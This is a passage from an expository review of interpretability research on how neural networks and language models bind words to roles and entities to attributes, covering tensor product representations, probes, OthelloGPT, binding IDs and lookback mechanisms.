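| Move a letter from one list to the other | Role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Role | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Role | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Role | 95.8% |

All but one of these accuracies are above the overall average, so some of the other kinds of edit must have worked less well.

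A filler edit might start with the prompt −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. Wherever the formula has a term for 3 as the second number, the experimenters subtract it and add the corresponding term for 8. The edited vectors now represent an 8, so GPT-OSS should answer −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4, even though the prompt still contains a 3.

A role edit keeps the word and changes its position. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the experimenters subtract "polite" as an adjective of the object and add "polite" as an adjective of the subject. If GPT-OSS is asked to put the sentence into the present tense, it should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". Moving a relative clause requires many such changes at once, and in one example it also required the model to change a verb from singular to plural.

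Some transformers add a vector for each position to their input, and a role edit might work simply by changing that vector. GPT-OSS has no such vectors and uses position only when self-attention compares tokens, so any position information in its hidden states must have emerged through training.

McCoy and colleagues then repeated the edits but changed only the edited word's vectors. Filler edits generally worked almost as well as before, but role edits became much less accurate. They infer that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself but spreads information about structure over many tokens.

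This makes sense if the model identifies a word from the vector at that word's own token. Changing 3 to 8 there is then enough, even if later vectors still contain traces of the 3. But the relation between "polite" and "tourists" involves two words. If the experimenters edit only "polite", the vector for "tourists" may still indicate that an adjective describes the tourists, and the vector for "economists" still has no such indication.

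### Sentence structure or word order

The role edits might only move a word from one numbered position to another. Bidirectional roles, which record only word order, had fitted GPT-OSS nearly as well as syntactic roles on the language tasks. To separate the two explanations, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
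- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Suppose we edit both sentences so that "popular" describes the librarian instead of the tutor. The word moves from fifth to eighth place in both, but the grammatical change differs. In the first sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase within the subject to the direct object. In the second, it stops modifying the main noun of the direct object and joins a phrase within that object.

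The experimenters applied each edit to the sentence it was made for and to the other sentence. If the edits only changed word order, they would work on either sentence. The test covered two tasks, moves in both directions, and sentences with either a prepositional phrase or a relative clause. Edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were made for. With prepositional phrases, they worked at most 7% of the time on the other sentence, which is strong evidence that the edits depend on grammar.

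With relative clauses, the mismatched edits worked between 0% and 61% of the time. The highest rates came from moving "careful" to an earlier position in these sentences:

- "The miner who the professor stops advises the careful ambassador."
- "The miner stops the professor who advises the careful ambassador."

Word order may contribute to the success of these edits. But "ambassador" is the object of "advises" in both sentences, so GPT-OSS may give it similar grammatical roles, which would also make the edits partly interchangeable.

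### A bound pair or a single code

Successfully editing one constituent does not show that the network combines "cats" with a general subject role. An experimenter who knew the codes for cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject could subtract one and add the other, and the network would respond correctly even if the two codes were unrelated. The same is true of moving a word to a new role.

To distinguish a rule from a list of separate codes, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without certain role-filler pairs, then tested it on inputs that contained them. They left out every letter list with any of these pairs: A in first place, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth. They also left out the corresponding positions counted from the end, so that the bidirectional scheme could not supply the missing information. They withheld nothing from the networks' own training, so the test concerns how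 networks encode pairs they may already know, not whether they can handle new ones, which they often do badly.

A small example shows how the formula can predict a pair it has never seen. Let the filler vectors be (1, 0) for "cats", (0, 1) for "dogs" and (1, 1) for "wolves". The vector for "wolves" is the sum of the other two, and the tensor product preserves this relation in every role:

$$\text{wolves} \otimes r = \text{cats} \otimes r + \text{dogs} \otimes r.$$

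The fit can estimate the vector for "wolves" from sentences in which wolves are the object. If the network's codes for cats and dogs as subjects are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), the code for wolves as subject must be (2, 3, 2). In a network with a separate arbitrary code for every pair, the true code could be any vector, such as (−4, 1, 0).

The prediction depends on short filler vectors. With longer ones, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the matrix W can again give every pair its own code, and nothing follows about wolves as subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the fitting error:

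$$\lambda \sum_k \sqrt{\sum_i f_{ik}^2}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the k-th number in the vector of filler i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a second term penalizes the role vectors in the same way. Coordinate k adds nothing to the filler penalty only if it is zero in every filler vector, so the fit tends to leave coordinates unused. The experimenters chose λ using some of the withheld pairs and tested the formula on others.

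On full-stop vectors from three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on the pairs used to choose λ from 0% to between 86% and 90%. A formula can therefore fit familiar pairs well and still miss the common rule completely. The penalty cannot create that rule in the network, since the formula is fitted without the network's vectors for the missing pairs.

### The baseline and the results

Even without a rule, a guesser could place some letters correctly by elimination. For example, suppose the formula was fitted to lists that never have A in first place, C in third or D in fourth, and is then tested on the list A M C D Q W. The other three pairs are familiar, so the guesser can put M, Q and W in second, fifth and sixth place. Even if the guesser also knows that the remaining letters are A, C and D, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them and only one is right, so a random guess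 succeeds one time in six.

A guesser who knows which letters are missing but not where they go can arrange n withheld pairs in n! ways, so the expected accuracy is 1/n!. This is 100% for one pair, 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four. A test with one withheld pair is therefore uninformative, and the most informative tests withhold several. If the guesser did not know which of the 26 letters were missing, the chance of getting three right would be only 1 in 17,576.

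For the letter-list networks, the formula's accuracy was well above the baseline on larger numbers of withheld pairs, except for the standard transformer that interleaves lists. In some cases accuracy stayed near 100% regardless of how many pairs were withheld, while in others it varied widely between runs. The exception is puzzling because the formula had scored 100% for that kind of network on lists containing two of the withheld pairs used to choose λ.

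Full-stop vectors in all seven language models also gave results well above the baseline, except for some in the first layer. For this test, McCoy and colleagues used texts with a fixed pattern, so that a noun withheld from the subject role also never appeared in the subject's usual position.

GPT-OSS passed five of its six tasks, failing only arithmetic. In the arithmetic examples used to choose λ, the formula reached only 43% with two withheld pairs, below the 50% baseline. The true baseline is probably higher, because swapping the two numbers in a multiplication does not change the answer. The failure may reflect the limits of the fit, since there are only ten digits from which to learn a rule and many more nouns in the language tasks. GPT-OSS might also encode each number in each position separately. Editing numbers still worked 97.8% of the time, so edits can succeed even without evidence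 for a common rule.

McCoy and colleagues checked the method on two encoders whose structure they knew. One computed a tensor product from random filler and role vectors. The other was the encoder mentioned earlier, which adds up a separate random vector for each pair. They kept both encoders fixed and trained only a decoder to copy the lists, because training the encoders might have made the separate codes regular. Both networks were over 99% accurate.

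The formula fitted both encoders on familiar pairs, but on withheld pairs it worked well for the tensor product encoder and failed completely for the other. Success on withheld pairs is therefore good evidence for a common rule. It does not rule out additional codes for particular pairs, because the decoder can identify the letter or word when enough of the pattern is right.

### Words, classes and their combinations

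Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for such pair-specific information in language models. They examined words that occur in two classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, or a noun as a subject and as an object. For each word i in each class c, they averaged the hidden states from many sentences and split the average into four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

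The first part, μ, is the overall average. The word contributes α, the class contributes β, and what remains for that word in that class is γ, which Houghton and colleagues call the interaction. To avoid mistaking noise for an interaction, they calculated the parts separately on two halves of the set of sentences and measured how well the results agreed.

They applied this to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the last layer, the three parts had these shares of the variation between the averages:

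| | Word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb | 66–85% | 4–8% | 10–24% |
| Subject or object | 83–90% | 5–10% | 5–9% |

The interaction was near zero before the first layer and grew with depth. It also contained information about the class. After removing the class difference shared by all words, Houghton and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the two uses of a single word. In the largest models, the probes were 90% to 94% accurate for nouns and verbs and 80% to 84% for subjects and objects, compared with about 50% with shuffled labels.

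Houghton and colleagues conclude that language models combine abstract information about words and classes with information specific to each combination. However, an interaction does not have to come from a separate code for each pair. Suppose a network represents each use of a word by one number, the product of a word value and a class value. Let the word values be 1 for "walk" and 2 for "run", and the class values 2 for nouns and 6 for verbs:

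| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 2 | 6 |
| run | 4 | 12 |

The overall average is 6. "Walk" is 2 below it on average, and nouns are 3 below it, so adding these contributions predicts 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 for "walk" as a noun. The actual value is 2, which leaves an interaction of 1. This network has an interaction even though it follows a single rule, a tensor product with vectors of length one.

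An interaction can also arise when the training language has none. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which words and classes made separate, additive contributions to the prediction of the next token. Networks with a non-linear hidden layer sometimes developed an interaction, but in the widest ones it typically accounted for only about 0.6% of the variation, much less than in the language models.

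The shared class component supports the idea that different words use a common role code. The interaction could come from multiplicative binding, from stored codes for particular pairs, or from both. Withholding some word-class combinations and trying to predict their interactions from the others could help separate these possibilities.

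## Separate directions or shared roles and fillers

Many researchers who study hidden states work with a simpler idea than role-filler binding. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of hidden states, and a hidden state h is the sum of the vectors $c_i$ for the concepts present:

$$h = \sum_i c_i.$$

Word vectors gave an early hint that networks represent features as directions, since "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if a single gender vector separated both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak one, in which they represent some that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week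 in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others.

### One direction for every pair

Like a bag of words, a sum of concept vectors can't distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck, as Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Treating "duck on top" and "duck underneath" as two concepts with separate directions avoids this problem. But this approach needs one direction for every filler-role pair, so 10,000 words in 20 roles would require 200,000 directions.

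A network may have room for all of these directions, since they only need to be nearly perpendicular to be distinguishable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The more serious problem, which Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about John-subject and John-object, is that nothing relates the two directions to each other.

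A tensor product representation (TPR) also gives every filler-role pair a direction, $W(f \otimes r)$. Any hidden state that fits the TPR formula is therefore a sum of these directions plus a constant. The TPR hypothesis is narrower because it requires the directions to be built from a shared set of filler and role vectors.

Sharing roles and fillers can save many parameters. If hidden states have 4,000 numbers, then 200,000 separate directions take 800 million parameters. With filler vectors of length 100 and role vectors of length 20, a TPR needs about 9 million, almost all in W. But the saving depends on keeping the filler vectors short, because with long ones W can encode every role-filler pair separately.

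Shared structure could also affect the search for directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a network stores an ordered pair of concept vectors x and y as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix, the dictionary would contain every concept twice, once as v and once as Av. They call these duplicates echo features. With tensor products, m concepts could produce up to m² directions, and an autoencoder would probably miss the rare combinations. If a single matrix mapped many directions in a real dictionary onto their duplicates, that would be strong evidence of shared structure.

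### The Othello board

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for shared structure in OthelloGPT, a network with known directions. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. It predicts legal moves from the list of earlier moves and never receives the board itself.

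Linear probes can nevertheless read the board from the model's hidden states if they classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues, these probes reached 99% accuracy, while probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75%. Each square therefore has three possible labels, which Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg call colours: empty, current player and opponent.

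The usual method has a separate direction for each of the 192 square-colour pairs. With hidden states of 512 numbers, that makes 98,304 parameters. The TPR probe treats squares as roles and colours as fillers:

1. A linear map M turns the hidden state into a binding matrix B with 52 rows and 2 columns.
2. Each square has a learned vector $r_s$ of 52 numbers, and each colour has a learned vector $f_c$ of 2 numbers.
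3. The score for colour c on square s is $r_s^{\top} B f_c$, and the colour with the highest score is the prediction.

This probe also reaches 99% accuracy, with 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters. It only has to read the board, whereas a TPDN must also reproduce the rest of the hidden state.

The difference in parameter counts exaggerates the benefit of sharing. The prediction for a square depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two directions per square are enough. Those directions would take 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters, and the TPR probe needs only about 14% fewer.

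The length of the square vectors also matters. If they have 64 numbers, the first square can have the vector (1, 0, 0, …), the second (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. Each square then has its own row of B, which M can fill with two directions unrelated to any other square. Such a full-dimensional probe may be the separate linear probes written in another form. As expected, when Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg multiplied out its weights, the resulting directions matched those of the linear probes almost perfectly.

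With 52 numbers, the squares can't all have their own rows and must share some of the directions. High accuracy is therefore more informative, although any set of directions with some redundancy can be compressed. To check for this, the researchers compressed the linear probes with a standard method that ignores squares and colours. With about as many parameters as the TPR probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate, and they needed about 1.5 times as many to reach 99%. This favours the TPR probe, but the comparison is uneven because the TPR probe was trained for accuracy at its final size, while the linear probes were compressed only after training. A low-rank probe trained from scratch might do better.

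Another control shows that probe accuracy alone can't distinguish separate directions from shared roles and fillers. The researchers gave every square-colour pair its own random vector and represented each board as the sum of 64 of them. A TPR probe trained on these sums also reached 99% accuracy, even though the vectors for different pairs were unrelated.

The learned square vectors provide better evidence. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than in the controls. The row and column distances between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random codes. OthelloGPT's directions for nearby squares are therefore related in a way that the probe's design and the usual course of the game do not fully explain. This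 structure among the squares does not show that the whole board shares one set of colour vectors. Withholding some square-colour pairs would test that more directly.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also edited the board. To change the colour of a square, they computed

$$\Delta B = r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top},$$

translated this change back into the space of hidden states, and added it at every layer. OthelloGPT should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It did so with almost no errors on 1,000 test cases, even when the edit changed several squares at once. But adding the directions from the ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The edits therefore show that OthelloGPT uses the board information that both probes read, but not which description of it is better. The researchers explicitly do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board as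 a TPR.

### Deriving other methods from a fitted formula

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs explain why four common methods work: vector analogies, linear probes, sparse autoencoders and patching. Explaining results that seemed unrelated would make the theory more credible. They started with the fitted formulas described earlier for recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists and for simple sentences. For the sentences, the formulas explained at least 90% of the variation (R²) in text-embedding models and more than 60% in language models.

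The derivation for analogies is short. Let ⟨2 1 7⟩ be the hidden state for the list 2, 1, 7. If hidden states are linearly transformed TPRs, then

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle = W(f_2 \otimes r_{1st} + f_1 \otimes r_{2nd} + f_7 \otimes r_{3rd}) + b,$$

$$\langle 2\,5\,7\rangle = W(f_2 \otimes r_{1st} + f_5 \otimes r_{2nd} + f_7 \otimes r_{3rd}) + b.$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels everything except the changed position:

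$$\langle 2\,5\,7\rangle - \langle 2\,1\,7\rangle = W\big((f_5 - f_1) \otimes r_{2nd}\big).$$

The other digits do not appear in the result, so ⟨3 5 0⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ must be the same vector. Rearranging gives the analogy

$$\langle 2\,1\,7\rangle - \langle 3\,1\,0\rangle + \langle 3\,5\,0\rangle = \langle 2\,5\,7\rangle.$$

Such analogies identified the right list 99.2% of the time when they used the recurrent networks' own hidden states. Using the fitted formula to compute the difference worked at least as well across the models tested.

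Zhang and McCoy also constructed the other three methods from the formula:

- **Linear probes.** They reversed W, unbound the role, and compared the result with each filler vector. These three steps are linear, so they combine into a single probe. For subjects, it was 90% accurate on the embedding model ModernBERT, compared with 99% for an ordinary trained probe. On EmbeddingGemma, both were close to 100%.
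- **Sparse autoencoders.** They built an autoencoder with one feature for each of the 159 filler-role pairs. It reconstructed 92% to 99% of the variation in the hidden states.
- **Patching.** A language model read "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and had to supply the last word. Copying part of its state from a run with "linguist" as the subject can change the answer to "linguist". Adding the difference between the two subjects, computed from the formula, had almost exactly the same effect at every layer and token, with correlations of at least 0.9998.

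### Separate directions make the same predictions

These derivations show that TPRs would make the four methods work, but not that the methods work because of TPRs, since another account might make the same predictions. To test whether separate directions also predict these results, let c(5, 2nd) be an arbitrary vector for "5 in second place", unrelated to the vector for 5 in any other place. Then ⟨2 5 7⟩ − ⟨2 1 7⟩ equals c(5, 2nd) − c(1, 2nd), which again does not depend on the other digits. The analogy therefore follows from addition alone, as does the patching result, which needs only the difference between two subject vectors. The autoencoder's 159 features are themselves separate directions.

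The constructed probes are not necessarily stronger evidence, even though the subject and object probes use the same filler vectors. They would work just as well if W gave each of the 159 pairs an arbitrary direction, as long as these directions were linearly independent, because reversing W would turn each one back into the right pair. W could do this because the filler vectors had 128 or 256 numbers for only 82 words, and the role vectors had four numbers for three roles.

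Zhang and McCoy argue that TPRs can also describe networks that the linear representation hypothesis can't. In one recurrent network that reversed lists, a linear probe identified the first digit only 59% of the time, yet the decoder was almost perfect when given the fitted vectors. This challenges the idea that a linear probe can always read what a network represents, but it is compatible with each role-filler pair having its own direction, because the fitted formula is itself a sum of one fixed vector per pair.

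One result suggests that fixed vectors are too rigid. The constructed autoencoder reconstructed 98% of the variation in GPT-OSS's vectors, while the formula explained 74%. The formula's input is the list of words and roles, so each word-role pair always contributes the same amount. The autoencoder receives the hidden state and can weight each pair differently depending on the sentence. The linear representation hypothesis usually allows such weights.

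The two accounts make different predictions for pairs left out of the fit. The successful tests on withheld pairs, described earlier, therefore support shared fillers and roles more strongly than all four derivations do.

### A probe with binding built into its target

Vectors can also be bound without tensor products. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) uses a code that binds two words directly, without a separate set of role vectors. Each of 2,996 concepts has a random vector of 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and binding multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, with only four entries, if "Mexico" is (1, −1, 1, −1) and "peso" is (1, 1, −1, −1), their product is (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying that product by "Mexico" again recovers "peso".

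The experimenters gave six language models unfinished analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They had trained a non-linear network for each model to turn its hidden states into the code

$$(\text{Denmark} \odot \text{krone}) + (\text{Mexico} \odot \text{peso}),$$

where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Unbinding "Mexico" from the output should then give "peso", plus some noise from the other pair.

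On average, the probe's top result was the missing word in 83% of cases, and it recovered both that word and its partner in 76%. When the experimenters scrambled the hidden states, the missing word was the top result in 8% of cases. The probe did much worse on arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", for which it found no concept in 89.5% of cases, averaged over two models.

The scrambling test shows that the probe needs information from the hidden states, but not that those states contain a bound pair. Training and testing used the same word pairs and changed only the wording of the analogies. The probe could therefore have learned that Mexico goes with peso, and supplied "peso" whenever the hidden state indicated Mexico and currencies. When the correct word was not among Llama 4's five most likely next words, the probe still found the right pair 70% of the time. Bronzini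 and colleagues suggest that the model encodes the answer but often fails to output it. However, a probe that had memorised the pairs could produce the same result.

Testing the probe on new word pairs would help, but success would not show whether the binding happens in the language model or in the probe. The experimenters chose a code that multiplies words together, and a probe with at least 55 million parameters can learn to do that multiplication itself. The main version of the method also can't turn an edited code back into a hidden state, so it can't test whether the language model uses the pair.

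## How language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

A language model can learn from its training text that Mexico's currency is the peso and store the fact in its weights. But prompts also contain pairings that the model has never seen before:

"Alice lives in the capital of France, and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Which city is Bob's home?"

To answer "Bangkok", the model must link Bob to Thailand, and only its hidden states for this prompt can carry that information. A list of who or what fills general roles such as "resident" and "country" would not show who lives where, because Alice and Bob are both residents and France and Thailand are both countries. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem with their two-clause sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

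### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models link entities to their attributes with internal tags, which they call binding IDs. In a prompt that pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. The tags do not depend on the words, so the first pair in any such prompt gets the same tag.

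In the simplest version, the model adds the tag to the vector for the word. If k is the number of the pair, the states for an entity e and an attribute a are

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \quad \text{and} \quad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The tag has one form for entities, $b_E$, and another for attributes, $b_A$. Two words have "the same tag" if they share $k$, even if the added vectors differ.

Feng and Steinhardt tested three predictions, mostly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. The first, factorizability, is that the vectors at an attribute's token contain nothing that affects the answer except the attribute and its tag. Suppose a second prompt says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Japan, and the experimenters copy its vectors for "Italy", from every layer, over those for "France" in the first prompt. The model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob in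 Bangkok, and the results followed this pattern. If the vectors for "Italy" had recorded that Italy belongs to Carol, they should not have worked for Alice. When the experimenters also replaced Alice's vectors with Carol's, the model answered Rome for Carol and gave no clear answer for Alice.

The second prediction is position independence. LLaMA models use position only when self-attention compares tokens, so an experimenter can change where a vector appears to be without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the vectors for the two people past each other until they had traded places. The answers hardly changed, but they would have swapped if the model matched people to countries by position. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country came later, no matter who lived there. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it in their accuracy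 scores.

Additivity, the third prediction, allows a more direct test. The experimenters averaged the vectors for the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average for the first country. This cancels out the differences between individual countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap the countries' tags. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original text.

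| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length added instead | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

A model choosing at random between the two candidate answers would have scored about 0.5. Scores near 0 mean that the tested model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both sides made them match again and restored the original answers.

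The model could also reason further from the altered states. In a harder task, the prompt added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked which colour Elizabeth likes, so the model had to link Elizabeth to France, France to Paris, and Paris to tan. A 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.73 to 0.79 without edits, 0.24 to 0.28 with the tags swapped on one side, and 0.71 to 0.77 with the tags swapped on both sides.

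If the tags are general, tags from one task should work in another. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from sentences about favourite foods, and 0.71 with tags from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with about 0.3 for random vectors. Tags from prompts that list all the people before all the countries gave 0.87, so the tags do not depend on an entity and its attribute being in the same clause. Every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the edits worked better in larger models.

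Such tags could help people monitor what a model has inferred from a text. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed propositional probes, which read entities and attributes from the hidden states and join those that belong together into statements such as lives(Alice, Paris). *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a text implies that the CEO is a woman, because the CEO lives in Canada and "the person living in Canada is female". A probe that reads the binding should recover this pairing even though stereotypes would suggest "male". The paper also describes a subspace that encodes such relations and that kept its overall structure when the experimenters shuffled the text.

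Binding IDs are not the only method that models use. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task that lists labelled options before a film review:

- Prompt 1: "C: Negative", then "A: Positive"
- Prompt 2: "A: Negative", then "C: Positive"

"Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so copying its vectors from one prompt to the other would change nothing if they contained only the word and a tag for the first pair. But copying just the vectors for the ending "ative" and the space after it almost completely switched the label the model chose, so those vectors must contain the label itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding. They found it in Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions, which they used because the original 30-billion-parameter model could not do the task.

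### Tags compared with tensor products

Binding IDs and tensor product representations (TPRs) store the information about a pair in different places. A TPR can hold several pairs in one vector. If its roles are the people and its fillers are the countries, swapping the countries changes the table, just as swapping the nouns did in "cats chase dogs".

Added tags could not do this in a single vector. If we add up the four words and their tags, the total is

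$$\text{Alice} + b_E(1) + \text{France} + b_A(1) + \text{Bob} + b_E(2) + \text{Thailand} + b_A(2),$$

and it stays the same when France and Thailand trade places. The tags work only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. "France" and the first tag share one vector, while "Thailand" and the second tag share another.

Each of these vectors could still fit the TPR formula, with the word as the filler of one role and the tag as the filler of another. But the vector for "France" would then contain "France" and "pair 1", not "Alice". Alice and France are paired because their vectors have the same tag, so a method that examines one vector at a time would miss the pairing. Direct binding is closer to a TPR because one vector holds both members of the pair, although the multiple-choice experiment does not show whether the model multiplies them or combines them another way.

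The two codes can coexist in a model. McCoy and colleagues found that the vector at a full stop contains much of the preceding sentence, and that GPT-OSS relies on vectors that combine a word with its context. A model could use tags to find Bob's country and also build a summary of the whole sentence.

### Tags and order

The position test does not show what the tags encode. The model computed Alice's vectors while she was still the first person in the text, so the vectors could have encoded "first" before the experimenters moved them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for this order information in prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of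 the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the vectors for the boxes lay along one direction in the order the text mentioned them.

Shifting a box's vector along this direction changed the model's answer. One prompt listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and ended with "Box Z contains the", where the right answer was "coffee". Dai and colleagues shifted the vector for "Z" by one to six equal steps. The model's answers were, in order, "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Each step moved the answer about one place along the list, but the third step gave "map" again instead of "coat". The researchers explain that each place in the order occupies a stretch of a continuous line, so a step can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it.

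Dai and colleagues put filler phrases such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifted every later token without changing the order of the boxes. Values along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler, so the direction does not simply encode token position.

The order codes of objects and boxes were nearly as strongly correlated in texts where the objects and boxes had nothing to do with each other, such as "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The model therefore seems to number things as they appear, whether or not they belong together. In ordinary lists, the first object is in the first box, so matching the numbers gives the right answer even though the numbers alone do not record that an object is in a box.

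### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses order codes to find an answer. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" describes a pattern called a lookback, in which the model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may need, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Self-attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to the later token.

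Answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. The vector for "coffee" contains the order codes for the second character and the second object, which serve as addresses. Its payload is the code for "second drink". The question supplies pointers for Carla and the cup, and the match brings "second drink" to the final token.
2. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer to the token "coffee", and the match brings forward the word itself.

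Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model learns this method because it processes the story before the question. If it stores addresses beside useful content, it is prepared for many questions and doesn't have to work out all the answers in advance.

They tested the account by copying the final token's state from another story into the original one. The other story described Carla first and gave her tea. Under the account, its final state should at some stage contain the pointer "first drink" and later the word "tea". In Llama-3-70B, copying the state from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Neither story has "beer" as its answer, but beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied state must have pointed the model to that position.

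Other swaps located the addresses by exchanging the relevant information between the two drinks' tokens, which redirected the answer most reliably in layers 33 to 38. When the story also said that one character could see the other, the model used another lookback to retrieve what the observed character had done. All the stories had two characters and a fixed sentence pattern, and the model had answered all of them correctly, so these experiments explain only how the method works when it succeeds.

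### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Order codes work well with two or three pairs but not with twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks and two of the models on all ten of their tasks. They found that models combine three mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism uses the place of the pair in the list, such as "second pair".
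- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, the model looks for the food whose vector contains "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model obtained at an earlier step.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer appears in the text before the word used to ask about it, even though the mechanism seems circular. Suppose the text is "Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?" The vector for "Ann" cannot contain "pie", which comes later in the text, so the lexical mechanism cannot find Ann by searching for "pie". However, the vector for "pie" can contain a pointer back to Ann.

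All three usually lead to the same answer, so the experimenters designed pairs of prompts to separate them:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Other: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the last token's state from the other prompt into the original one, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer.

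| Mechanism | Information in the copied state | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | pie |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the other prompt, so the copied state might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer. To check this, the experimenters changed the answer in the other prompt to "cod", which does not occur in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state from the same layer, but it did when they copied it from the next one. The state at the earlier layer therefore contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

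With 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other mechanisms mattered more. The lexical mechanism was most important when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the mixture with a formula for the score of the i-th candidate answer:

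$$Y_i = w_{pos}\, N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{lex}\,[i = i_L] + w_{ref}\,[i = i_R].$$

The three mechanisms pick out the places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the weights w set the strength of each mechanism. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favour exactly one candidate. N is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width σ depends on the place in the list.

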